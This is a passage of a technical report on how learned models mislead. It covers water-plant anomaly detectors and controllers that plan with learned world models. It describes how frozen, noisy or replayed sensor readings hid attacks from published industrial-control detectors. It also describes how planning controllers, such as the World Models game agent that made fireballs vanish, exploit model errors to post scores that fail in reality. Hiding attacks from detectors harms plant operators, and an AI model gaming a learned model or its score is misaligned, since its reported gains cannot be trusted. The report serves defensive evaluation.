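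PASAD compares a sensor's recent history with the centre of a cluster formed by its normal history. Readings frozen at their average fall near that centre, so PASAD missed attacks that used them. It also missed most attacks when the readings were random noise, in which a tank level jumps up and down every second. Erba and Tippenhauer conclude that PASAD had learned how the readings were distributed but not how the process changes over time.

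The autoregressive model predicts each reading from a weighted sum of earlier ones, and no signal is easier to predict than a constant. If the last 20 readings all equal the average, the model predicts roughly the average again, so the error is close to zero. A low prediction error therefore shows that a signal is predictable, but not that it is physically possible.

The mined rules failed for a different reason. Each has the form "if X, then Y", so readings can violate it only when X occurs. When the readings show nothing happening at the plant, few of the conditions are met, and the detector has almost no rules to check.

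The support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between normal and abnormal examples, was the only detector that frozen readings did not fool. It receives three sensor readings and the same sensors' readings 100 time steps later. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without the later readings, its recall fell to zero for one type of frozen reading. When it had both times but only one sensor, its recall fell to zero for every type of artificial reading. Training on normal data alone did not weaken the full version, so its resistance came from combining several sensors and two times rather than from training on attacks.

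Even this version failed when an attacker replayed genuine earlier readings from all three sensors. Those readings are physically possible, so comparing them with each other does not reveal the attack. Detecting it requires a measurement the attacker does not control.

The tests were limited in several ways. Only PASAD ran on data from the real plant, and Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the other detectors from published descriptions. The support vector machine also had an easier task, with three sensors in a simulator. But a later study of six detectors, *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022), also found that they were generally vulnerable to readings constructed without any knowledge of the process. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in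 Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that attackers can hide attacks from detectors based on autoencoders, LSTMs and convolutional networks, including on a real testbed.

### Rules from physics and from the control program

An invariant rule is a condition that the plant must satisfy at all times. For a tank with a constant cross-section A, conservation of water gives

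h(t + Δt) = h(t) + (inflow − outflow)·Δt / A

where h is the water level. Suppose the tank's cross-section is 1.5 m², and 2.5 m³ flows in and 2.0 m³ flows out each hour. The level should rise by about 5.6 mm a minute. If the level sensor shows no change for ten minutes while the flow meters keep these values, at least one reading must be wrong.

The check works best over minutes or perhaps an hour. In one second, the level rises by less than 0.1 mm, which sensor noise can easily hide. Over a day, small errors in the flow meters add up. If the inflow meter reads 2% too high, the expected level rises by an extra 33 mm an hour, or 0.8 m a day.

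Engineers also derive rules from the plant's control program, such as "if the tank is low, the inlet valve is open". This rule describes the controller's behavior rather than a physical constraint, since the tank could stay low with the valve shut. It still helps detect attacks, because an attacker who shuts the valve when the tank is low breaks the rule, which shows that the controller no longer controls the valve. The same correlation, produced by feedback, would mislead an engineer estimating the valve's effect. The rule also causes false alarms when an engineer changes the control program.

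Writing such rules by hand is slow, and they can be slightly wrong. Feng and colleagues give an example from WADI, a water distribution testbed linked to SWaT. A hand-written rule that required a valve to be off when a tank level was below 60 caused 55 false alarms. A rule their software found in the plant's records used 59.04 instead and caused none. In *SAIN*, Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues propose rules that depend on the controller's current state, since the same reading can be normal in one state and wrong in another.

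### Rules from records

Feng and colleagues' software first turns the readings into simple conditions, such as whether a pump is on, how fast a level is changing, or whether a reading has passed the value at which a valve usually switches. SWaT's records gave 195 conditions. The software then looks for sets of conditions X and Y such that Y was true every time X was true:

σ(X and Y) / σ(X) = 1

Here σ is the support, the share of time steps at which the conditions hold.

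Many coincidences would meet this requirement alone. Suppose pump B is off 99% of the time and has no connection with pump A. If A runs on 100 separate occasions, the chance that B is off on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happened, the software would conclude that B must be off whenever A is on. With 195 conditions, there are 37,830 ordered pairs to test, and many more combinations of at least three.

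Feng and colleagues therefore keep a rule only if its conditions hold together often enough. If Z contains all the conditions in the rule, its support must satisfy

σ(Z) > max(γ · s, θ)

where s is the support of the rarest condition in Z, and γ and θ are thresholds. A rule with only one condition on the "if" side always passes the γ part, because that condition is the rarest and the others always hold with it. For such rules, the protection against coincidence comes from θ.

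However, support counts seconds, not separate occasions. In the looser of Feng and colleagues' two SWaT settings, the minimum support θ was 8%, or 9.6 hours of the five training days. One uninterrupted ten-hour pump run could meet this minimum, even though it provides little more evidence than a single event.

As a second check, Feng and colleagues run the rules on two more days of normal operation and choose thresholds that keep false alarms below a limit. This removes many coincidental rules but cannot remove one that reflects the plant's routine. If the backup pump stayed off for all seven days, the rule "the backup pump is off" passes both checks, then raises a false alarm on the first day someone needs the pump. They acknowledge that records covering only part of normal operation can lead to many false alarms.

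About 65% of the SWaT rules linked stages that were not next to each other. Feng and colleagues count this as an advantage, because engineers seldom write such rules and an attacker would find it harder to satisfy them all. Some of these links probably reflect water passing through the whole plant, but others may exist only because the stages followed the same daily rhythm, and one week of records is not enough to tell which are which.

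The table compares the detectors on SWaT. Feng and colleagues tuned the LSTM and the mined rules so that each raised false alarms on at most 0.01% (strict) or 0.1% (looser) of validation readings.

| Detector | Attack readings flagged | Average share of each attack type flagged | Normal readings flagged | Attack types detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 hand-written rules | 76% | 30% | 0.51% | 18 of 36 |
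| LSTM, strict | 7% | 6% | 0.04% | 6 of 36 |
| LSTM, looser | 62% | 10% | 0.57% | 11 of 36 |
| 5,805 mined rules, strict | 71% | 30% | 0.03% | 19 of 36 |
| 17,737 mined rules, looser | 79% | 49% | 0.12% | 33 of 36 |

The mined rules detected more attack types than the LSTM and raised fewer false alarms. They also stayed closer to the looser limit on false alarms, so drift seems to have affected them less. But Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt the method and could not reproduce the SWaT and WADI results. They lacked the original code and some of the settings, so their attempt does not show that the results are wrong, but the results still lack independent confirmation.

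Turning continuous readings into conditions is itself a weak point. If the boundary between "low" and "high" is in the wrong place, the error affects every rule that uses those labels. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes work at RWTH Aachen University that identifies this step as one of three reasons detectors cover less than their vendors promise.

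### Which sensor caused the alarm

An operator who receives an alarm needs to know where to look. A common method is to rank the devices by prediction error and start with the one that has the largest error. Earlier studies reported good results, but on few attacks. In one study, the method worked for eight of ten SWaT attacks. Another tested only two attacks, on a different dataset.

Fung and colleagues tested it on 156 manipulations of single devices, 67 from the SWaT and WADI recordings and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. They used five detectors: three neural networks and two models that treat each sensor separately (the autoregressive model and PASAD). The table shows how often the manipulated device ranked first or in the top ten when the alarm began.

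| Detector | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% |
| Gated recurrent network | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% |

Ten devices are about a fifth of those in the SWaT plant, so an operator still has a lot to check even when the attacked device ranks in the top ten.

The largest error often appears on a device that was not attacked, because the plant responds to the attack. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor caused the reverse osmosis stage to shut down. The error on that sensor was too small to trigger an alarm, and the detector did not raise one until more than 100 seconds later, after other devices had reacted. The model's correlations can also spread the error. If a network uses a tank level to predict whether a pump is running, a false level produces a wrong prediction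 for the pump, which then appears to be at fault even though its reading is correct.

More elaborate attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Fung and colleagues compared several, including SHAP and LEMNA, which measure how the output changes when the inputs are altered slightly. At the moment of the alarm, the best of these methods placed the manipulated device, on average, 19–26% of the way down the list. Ranking by error placed it 14–19% of the way down for the same three networks.

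Timing explains part of the poor performance. Each network received the previous 50 time steps as input, and the attribution methods worked best when the attack had started near the beginning of that window. For the convolutional network, SHAP placed the manipulated device 11% of the way down the ranking when the alarm came 50 to 99 time steps after the attack began, compared with 28% for earlier alarms and 18% for later ones. But only 10 of the 103 manipulations that this network detected set off the alarm in that period, and an operator does not know when an attack began. All the methods had trouble with actuators that switch between fixed states. Combining several methods worked better than using any one alone.

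More recent proposals use the plant's structure. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that SHAP, LEMNA and similar methods are impractical for large water systems because they focus on single readings, and it models interactions between sensors and actuators instead. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, from a KASTEL project with Carnegie Mellon University, describes a network that learns relations only between physically connected devices. This should rule out many accidental correlations between distant stages, but it also gives up the long-range rules that Feng and colleagues found useful.

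### How scoring can inflate the results

Accuracy, the share of all readings that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure of performance on this dataset. About 88% of the test readings are normal, so a detector that never raises an alarm would be about 88% accurate. PASAD had the same accuracy in Erba and Tippenhauer's test, although it flagged 63% of the attack readings.

Long attacks can also dominate the score. Feng and colleagues' looser LSTM flagged 62% of all attack readings but, on average, only 10% of the readings in each attack type. It must have done well on a few long attacks and missed most of the short ones. Even their count of detected attack types is lenient, because a type counts as detected if the detector flags a larger share of its readings than of normal readings. For the looser mined rules, flagging two seconds of a 1,000-second attack would be enough.

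Point adjustment can raise scores much further. Under this practice, a detector that flags any reading during an attack gets credit for flagging every reading in that attack. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at random on 1% of readings. If every attack lasts ten minutes, or 600 readings, the chance of at least one alarm during an attack is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%. Detection studies usually report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and has a maximum of 1. With SWaT's proportion of attack readings, the random detector's F1 score is about 0.02 without point adjustment and 0.96 with it.

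*PhaseNet++* (2026) calls point adjustment common but does not use it, and it sets its threshold from normal validation data rather than attack labels. But its test set combines 546 attack windows with 2,080 normal windows held out from other data. If the normal windows come from the same week as the training data, drift between the two recordings cannot cause false alarms in the test. Attacks also make up 21% of these windows, compared with 12% of readings in the usual test set, so a detector with the same error rates would have higher precision here.

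Some studies use the test data when designing the detector. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* recommends choosing sensors by comparing the training and test recordings when both are available. This removes sensors that would cause false alarms, but the operator of a working plant cannot make this comparison because the data the detector will monitor has not been recorded yet.

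Detectors trained on examples of attacks have a further advantage if the test contains the same kinds of attack. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) notes that published detection rates for such systems exceed 99%. When its researchers left some attacks out of the training data, the detectors did not generalise well enough to recognise them.

Recent results are more modest. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports a recall of 0.772 on SWaT for TranAD, a transformer-based detector, and a slightly lower recall but higher precision for its own method. A single recall figure covers attacks that differ widely. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) compared readings during attacks in SWaT, WADI and a third dataset, and found that attacks vary even within a dataset. In WADI, the amount of oscillation did not differ significantly between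 attacks and normal operation, so a detector that looked for oscillation would miss the attacks. Three of WADI's 15 attack periods change the readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise, which limits the recall of any detector trained only on normal operation.

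## Controllers that exploit the errors of a learned model

A controller that plans with a learned model can accidentally search for the model's errors, much as an attacker does deliberately to fool a detector. It compares the predicted results of many actions and picks the best, so it favors actions whose benefit the model overestimates. The thermostat model's reversed gain was enough to mislead a controller, but a search can go wrong even when a model's errors average out to zero.

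### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Suppose ten heating schedules would each cost €100 a week. A model predicts each cost with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €5. The lowest of the ten predictions will be €92.30 on average, so the controller's choice will appear to save €7.70 when it actually saves nothing. With 100 schedules the false saving grows to €12.50, and with 1,000 to €16.20.

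Real controllers compare far more options. Choosing one of five heating levels each hour for 12 hours gives 5¹², or about 244 million, schedules. The prediction errors for these schedules are correlated, because a model makes similar errors on similar schedules, and this weakens the effect. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the imaginary saving would halve. An error common to all schedules would not affect the choice.

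In this example every schedule costs the same, so the controller loses no money, but the saving it predicts does not appear. It loses money when the model's errors are larger outside the training regime. Suppose ten familiar schedules cost €100 each and ten unfamiliar ones cost €105, and the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of €1 for the familiar schedules and €5 for the unfamiliar ones. The controller then picks an unfamiliar schedule about 63% of the time, although all of them cost more. A test on held-out records would not reveal this, because the records contain only familiar schedules.

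### A near-perfect score in a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber documented an early case in their 2018 paper *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a computer game where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They trained networks on these recordings to predict what the player would see next and whether the player would die, then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned version of the game. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100.

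In early experiments the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Players cannot extinguish fireballs in the real game (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder by adding randomness to the network's predictions, because a trick that depends on one exact response then becomes unreliable.

| Randomness setting | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
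|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did no better than chance in the real one. The search only partly explains the result in the first row, because the learned monsters never fired at that setting and any controller would have survived there.

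Too much randomness made the learned game too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best amount only by playing the real game, and a reactor operator may not be able to run that many trials.

### Measuring disagreement between models

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a control policy, a rule for choosing actions, from fixed records. No new data arrive to correct a mistake, so researchers in this field have worked on the problem most directly. Their main safeguard has four steps:

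1. Train several models on the same records, each from different random starting weights.
2. For each candidate action, compare the models' predictions and measure how far apart they are.
3. Subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement, or forbid the action if the disagreement exceeds a threshold.
4. Search for the policy with the best remaining score.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, analysed the penalty version. If r is the predicted reward for an action and u is an estimate of the model's error, the controller maximizes

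r − λ·u

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalized total is a lower bound on the reward the policy will really earn. A policy that scores well after the penalty must then also do well in reality.

Nobody can calculate such a u for a real plant. Yu and colleagues instead used the largest standard deviation that any model in the group predicted, which describes expected noise rather than disagreement between the models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the variance across a group of models reflects both random noise and lack of data. A penalty based on this variance can therefore discourage a well-understood action just because its result varies.

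*MOReL* (2020) describes the version with a threshold. It measures the largest distance between any two of four models' predictions. If this distance exceeds the threshold, the simulated run ends with a large penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar conditions.

In the heating example, a penalty of twice the true standard deviation would reduce how often the controller chooses one of the €105 schedules from 63% to about 2%. But the penalty can also make the controller miss real savings. If there were only one unfamiliar schedule and it really cost €95, the controller would miss this saving about a quarter of the time without the penalty and about four-fifths of the time with it.

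### Gains and losses in simulation

Both papers tested their methods on simulated robots. The table compares these methods with an unprotected controller, with BRAC-v, which penalizes departures from the recorded actions, and with plain imitation of those actions. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. The "hopper" robot has one leg and the "walker" has two.

| Robot and source of records | Unprotected | MOPO | MOReL | BRAC-v | Imitation |
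|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, everything tried while learning | 50 | 68 | 94 | 1 | 12 |
| Walker, half-trained policy | 13 | 18 | 78 | 81 | 7 |
| Hopper, expert and weaker policies | 56 | 24 | 109 | 1 | 112 |

MOPO beat the unprotected method in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and recorded data that Yu and colleagues tested. The exception is the last row, where MOPO's penalty more than halved the score and imitation did best. The MOReL scores come from a separate paper that averaged results differently, so small differences between columns mean little.

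The penalty helped most when the task differed from the recorded one. Yu and colleagues took records of a four-legged robot running straight ahead and trained controllers to make it run at an angle of 30°. The controller trained without the penalty scored 14 points, the one trained with it (MOPO) scored 2,531, and the best recorded run would have scored 2,312 under the new reward.

*MOReL* also shows how exploitation develops during training. An unprotected policy at first improved in the real task (here a standard simulator) to about the level of earlier methods. After a few hundred more updates, its performance often fell quickly, as one would expect if the search had started to exploit the model's errors. Stopping training early might avoid this, but choosing when to stop requires tests outside the learned model.

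### Robots that learned from their own records

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied the disagreement penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the learned model but failed outside it, where the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot often stood still. A value of 1 worked best. They acknowledge that the right value depends on the task. An engineer may therefore need real trials to find it.

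They also trained a walking policy on about an hour of data from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware, but they published a video rather than scores. They claim that the method needs no physics simulator, but they report in the appendix that the real data did not show when the feet touched the ground and that learning from it alone was not fully stable. Adding simulated data made the policies more reliable.

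The penalty may also be less accurate than it looks. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the released model on 200 seconds of robot data. For 100-step (two-second) forecasts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, so disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worse, but it badly understated how wrong they were. Only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, as estimated from the disagreement, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

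One reason is that the released program starts each new step of all five models from their average prediction, which keeps them from drifting apart. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. A larger λ can correct a disagreement that is too small by a constant factor, but here the shortfall changes with forecast length. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on a walking robot is unknown.

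Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (*Learning to Race in Minutes*, 2026) trained a small one-wheeled robot, the Mini Wheelbot, to drive around a track. Their method ends a simulated run when one prediction is too uncertain or when smaller uncertainties add up. After 11 minutes of real driving, the robot averaged 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s under an existing controller that a person steered by joystick.

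That controller was not designed for racing, and the result comes from a single training run. The method also differs from learning on fixed records, because the robot repeatedly tried its latest policy and the researchers refitted the model to the new data. If a policy relied on a false prediction, the next drive could reveal the error. No run omitted the uncertainty limits, so the experiment does not show how much of the result came from them and how much came from the new data.

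Refitting the model may also improve the control of buildings. It could explain why Stoffel and colleagues got better control from a linear model refitted daily than from a more accurate neural network, although the two models also differed in other ways.

### When the models agree on the wrong answer

Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between models. Let model i predict

truth + b + eᵢ

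where b is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is its own. If b is 3 °C and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the models disagree by about 0.2 °C. Training 50 models instead of five would estimate this spread more precisely, but their average would still be wrong by about 3 °C.

A spurious correlation can cause such a shared error. Five linear models fitted to the thermostat record without excitation would all have the same reversed gain. Their predictions would be identical even at heating powers ten times higher than any in the record, so the penalty for disagreement would be zero everywhere. Such a penalty can even make the search more likely to exploit a shared error, because it removes competing actions on which the models disagree.

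The two pumps on one switch are a more favorable case. Copies of the model trained from different starting weights may attribute different shares of the flow to each pump. Their predictions for one pump running alone would then disagree, which would warn the controller. But a fitting procedure that favors small coefficients would make every copy divide the flow the same way, even if that division is wrong.

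Agreement between models is even less informative when they share parts of a network. The five ANYmal models share a core and differ only in their final layers. Singh notes that their predictions can therefore differ only in how those layers use the information that the core passes on.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found another case in which agreement is misleading. They used four simulated robot tasks to study models that compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state will change. Forecasts that began in an unfamiliar state tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The disagreement then fell, even though the forecasts no longer matched what the robot would do. In a comparison model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds, the predictions became unstable and the disagreement stayed high.

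This drift resembles the behavior of the building models, whose predictions returned to the usual temperatures. It can also make a policy look better than it is, because data from a competent controller often make successful states the familiar ones. Berger and colleagues found that forecasts overestimated the reward in such cases. They describe their evidence for the drift itself as qualitative.

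### Shorter plans, familiar actions and built-in physics

A shorter planning horizon gives errors less time to build up. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) gives a limit on how far the real reward can fall below the predicted one. If later rewards count almost as much as early ones, this limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon, so halving the horizon cuts it to about a quarter. But a short horizon can also lead to short-sighted decisions. A heating controller that plans two hours ahead at 3 a.m. does not account for the cold hours after six, so it would not use cheap night-time electricity to prepare for them. A short horizon also does not help if the first predicted response has the wrong sign.

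Frauenknecht and colleagues allow long plans but end them where the models disagree too much. They assume the models' predictions are unbiased wherever the disagreement is low. The thermostat models violate this assumption.

Staying close to recorded actions also protects against shared errors, as long as other conditions stay the same. If no record shows the heating off on a freezing night, the controller will not turn it off then, however cheap the models predict that to be. But a strict limit also keeps the controller close to the old one's behavior. BRAC-v scored 81 on the walker's records from one half-trained policy but only 1 on the hopper's more varied records. In the 30° running task it scored 2,333 points, about the same as the best recorded run. In another task, where a robot that had learned to run had to jump, the best such method scored 1,070, while the unprotected controller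 scored 2,971 and MOPO 4,017.

Physical constraints remove particular errors that a controller could exploit. A network whose response to heating has a fixed sign cannot predict that less heating will make the room warmer, but a controller can still exploit an overestimate of how much each kilowatt warms the room. The loss in accuracy from adding constraints depends on the building, as the results from Dübendorf and Syracuse showed.

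Tomar and colleagues call disagreement safeguards "unnecessarily pessimistic" and propose a different kind of structure, in which the model predicts each variable only from its direct causes. To find those causes, they compare records from different control policies and keep the inputs whose relation to the predicted variable stays the same. This comparison would expose the thermostat model's false slope, which changes whenever someone retunes the controller. The method loses this protection if a cause is missing from the records or if the plant has only ever had one controller. Their evidence comes from simulations, where changing the control policy is easy and safe. In a working plant, each new policy means running for a while under settings that nobody has tried there.

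## What the cases share, and which tests catch which failures

The seven cases have such different causes that a test suited to one can be useless for another. For example, comparing records from several control policies could expose a false heating gain, but not the Ishikari network's prediction of a flood without snow, because nobody controls the weather.

| Case | Source of the misleading relation | What the model got wrong | Impossible or only inaccurate | Test that exposed it |
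|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant under feedback | The controller adds heat when the room is cold | Heating cools the room | Impossible response | A second controller setting, or a step experiment |
| Room in Dübendorf | Heating runs only in cold seasons | The room is warmer with cooling than with heating | Impossible response | Two forecasts with different power schedules |
| Ishikari River | Warm air and melting snow arrive together | A spring flood without precipitation | Impossible | A run with precipitation set to zero |
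| Weather networks | The training data lack the strongest cyclones | Category 5 storms forecast as much weaker ones | Mostly inaccurate, but wind and pressure also disagree | Retraining without strong cyclones |
| Simulated orbits | Past positions predict the path without a force law | The force on the planet | Accurate paths, impossible forces | Further training to predict forces |
| Water plant detectors | One week of routine operation defines "normal" | Frozen readings pass as normal | Wrong verdict on impossible readings | Replacing attack readings with constants |
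| Controllers using learned models | The search favors errors that look like gains | Near-perfect play that fails in the real game | Impossible (fireballs vanish) | Running the controller outside the model |

In each case the usual score did little to reveal the failure, because it was measured under conditions like those in the training data. The causes differ more. In the heated room and the snowy river basin, two things always happened together, so a model could use one in place of the other. The weather networks had a gap in their data rather than a false relation. The controllers could fail even when the model's errors averaged zero.

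### One output or two

The thermostat model and the Dübendorf LSTM made predictions that each looked reasonable alone, so finding the fault required changing the input. Other faults can be found in a single output, such as a simulated ball that reverses direction in empty space or a simulated cyclone whose wind and pressure do not balance.

Software can apply a rule about single outputs to every forecast as it appears, while a response test needs a second run of the model each time. Neither needs a measurement of what really happened. The orbit network would have passed most checks of both kinds on its ordinary task, since it predicted the planets' motion correctly. Its fault appeared only when Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict something else.

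A test of one input also doesn't show how the model responds to the others. The constrained room model has a guaranteed response to heating but not to sunlight, and the Ishikari network responded sensibly to warmer air while creating water. A modeller therefore needs a separate response test for each input that a user may change.

### The share of predictions that break a known rule

Counting how often predictions break a physical rule is an older idea. In an early example, *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues, 2017) checked networks that predict a lake's water temperature from the weather, the date and the depth. The rule was that density should never fall with depth, because denser water lies below lighter water.

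They first converted each predicted temperature Y, in °C, into a density in kg/m³ with a standard formula:

ρ = 1000 × [1 − (Y + 288.9414)(Y − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (Y + 68.12963))]

They then compared neighbouring depths and reported the share of time steps at which denser water lay above lighter water. For example, water has a density of 998.23 kg/m³ at 20 °C and 998.02 kg/m³ at 21 °C, so a model that predicts 20 °C at a depth of 5 m and 21 °C at 6 m wrongly places denser water on top. Water is densest at about 4 °C, so below that temperature colder water is lighter and lies above warmer water. The conversion to density accounts for this.

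The check works without temperature measurements. Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota had only 7,072 of them from 34 years, but Karpatne and colleagues could check almost 300,000 predictions, made at half-metre depth intervals on about 13,000 days.

| Model of Lake Mille Lacs | Typical error (°C) | Time steps that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | 1.69 | Almost none |
| Neural network | 1.18 | About 73% |
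| Network that also receives the physics-based forecast | Below 1.18 | About 72% |
| The same network with a penalty for broken rules | 0.73 | Almost none |

The plain network was more accurate than the physics-based model but broke the rule on most days. On one date, the network that received the physics-based forecast closely matched all three measured densities, but below 6 m, where there were no measurements, it predicted that the water became lighter with depth.

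The 73% figure may make the errors seem worse than they are. The grid had about 23 depths per day, or 22 neighbouring pairs. If one bad pair is enough to count the whole day, and each pair independently had a 6% chance of being in the wrong order, about 74% of days would count as violations. In well-mixed water the temperature is nearly the same at every depth, so an error of a few hundredths of a degree can put a pair in the wrong order. Reporting the size of the violations as well as their number would distinguish these small errors from a badly wrong profile.

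Counting violations by depth and date gives lower figures. In *Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks For Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018), an ordinary network for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin had a typical error of 1.88 °C and 0.192 violations per depth and date. A recurrent network, which carries information from one day to the next, cut the error to 1.60 °C but had slightly more violations, 0.202. A version trained with physical constraints reached 1.48 °C and 0.073. A model can therefore improve on both measures, but lower error does not guarantee fewer violations.

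A model can have a low share of density violations and still be wrong. If it predicts the same temperature at every depth, it never breaks the density rule, however wrong that temperature is. A model can also put the layers in the right order but predict that the whole lake warmed on a day when it lost heat, which is why the 2018 work added an energy balance. Karpatne and colleagues also counted violations on the same grid of dates and depths that they used to calculate their training penalty. The near-zero result shows that the penalty worked on that grid, but a separate set of dates would have been a stronger test.

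An engineer can count violations of a physical rule before deployment on invented inputs, during operation on every forecast, and after an incident on the stored forecasts. The rule must hold for the quantities the model outputs. If a model outputs only river flow or one room temperature, there may be little to check beyond a simple bound.

### Validation on held-out regimes

Validation by regime holds out all the data from one regime at a time, rather than random days. A regime is any part of the data that differs in a way the modeller can name, such as one controller setting, one river basin, or all storms above a certain rainfall. The modeller fits the model to the remaining data, scores it on the held-out regime, and repeats this for each regime. The worst score matters as much as the average, because the system may spend the next month in the regime that produced it.

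In the thermostat example, testing on a month with a different controller setting can expose the false model. Suppose the log includes the disturbance d, and the controller setting was K = 0.5 throughout the training period. On random test hours from that period, the true model, y = 2u + d, and the false model, y = −2u, both have an NSE (the score used for river models) of 1. In a held-out month with K = 1, the true model still scores 1, but the false model scores 0 because it predicts twice the real deviation. When the room is 1 °C too cold, the false model predicts that it is 2 °C too cold.

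Without a record of d, however, the same test can favor the wrong model. In the held-out month, y = 2u, which has the correct gain but no information about the weather, scores −8, while the model in which heating cools the room scores 0. A new controller setting changes the misleading relation but doesn't remove it. A better test uses a held-out period in which someone varied the heating independently of the weather, provided the variation is large enough for its effect to stand out.

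Splitting a record by date is easier because it does not require a log of controller settings. Karpatne and colleagues trained on the beginning and end of each lake's record and tested on the middle, so that test days would not sit next to nearly identical training days, which would inflate the test score. But because the training data come from both before and after the test period, this split tests interpolation between years more than prediction of a changed lake. Yokoo and colleagues tested on later years, and their network's NSE was 0.88 on the training years and 0.80 on the test years. All of those years had snowy winters, so the test could not show how the network would perform without snow.

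Validation by regime requires measured outcomes from at least two regimes and cannot test conditions that appear in none of them. For example, no split of the Dübendorf records could have tested heating in July. The score is also for a model trained without the held-out regime, whereas engineers usually refit on all the data before deployment. The refitted model may be better, but nobody has tested it in the same way. The method is best suited to use before deployment, though records from a later incident can serve as another held-out regime.

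### Choosing the hard cases

Recent arguments about weather forecasts show how the choice of test cases can change the result. For example, if an evaluator scores only the days when a heat record was broken, false alarms do not count.

Wessel and colleagues found this effect in practice. On days with record heat, the average forecasts of the two AI ensembles were typically wrong by 1.4 to 2.9 °C, depending on the lead time, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 °C for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The statistically corrected ECMWF ensemble did about as well as the networks on this measure, although it predicted too many records. The networks did better on scores that included days without records. Defining a record in advance, as the study did, is useful, but the evaluator also has to score the days without records.

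Test results also depend on the reference data. *Beyond the record* (2026) repeated the comparison of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the physics-based HRES on records set in 2020. When ERA5 both defined the heat and cold records and served as the truth, all three networks had smaller errors than HRES. When the truth was the analysis from which HRES starts its forecasts, HRES had the smallest errors. Each type of model probably scores better against the data it was trained on or started from. The ranking also reversed for heat records that both HRES and a network had correctly forecast, so the earlier evidence that physics-based models are better at record heat and cold is weaker than it seemed.

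The result for wind was more consistent. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with every choice of reference data and at every lead time tested. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which scores forecasts by how well they could do after statistical correction, found the operational Pangu-Weather generally better than HRES for wind beyond one day ahead. A network's forecasts can therefore underpredict strong winds and still contain useful information about when they will occur. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) sets out a common design for finding which choices cause such disagreements. It uses the same 708 forecast start times, record thresholds and reference data for three networks and HRES.

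On a smaller scale, a plant engineer can also select test periods by their inputs, such as heavy rain or a new valve setting, rather than by the outcome the model is supposed to predict. If two sensors measure that outcome, scoring the model against each will show whether its apparent accuracy depends on the quirks of one sensor.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each new set of readings a score for how unlike the training records it is, and raises an alarm above a threshold. One of the simplest is the Mahalanobis distance:

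z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is their average in the training records, and Σ describes how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. Suppose heating power and outdoor temperature have a correlation of −0.9. If heating is one standard deviation above its average and temperature is one below, z ≈ 1. If both are one standard deviation above average, z = 20. Neither reading is unusual alone, so separate limits on each sensor would miss this combination.

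Other detectors measure how badly a network reconstructs the readings, how far the next reading is from its predicted value, or how much several models disagree. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on simulated spacecraft landings flown by a trained controller. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine types of fault, introducing the fault a third of the way through each flight.

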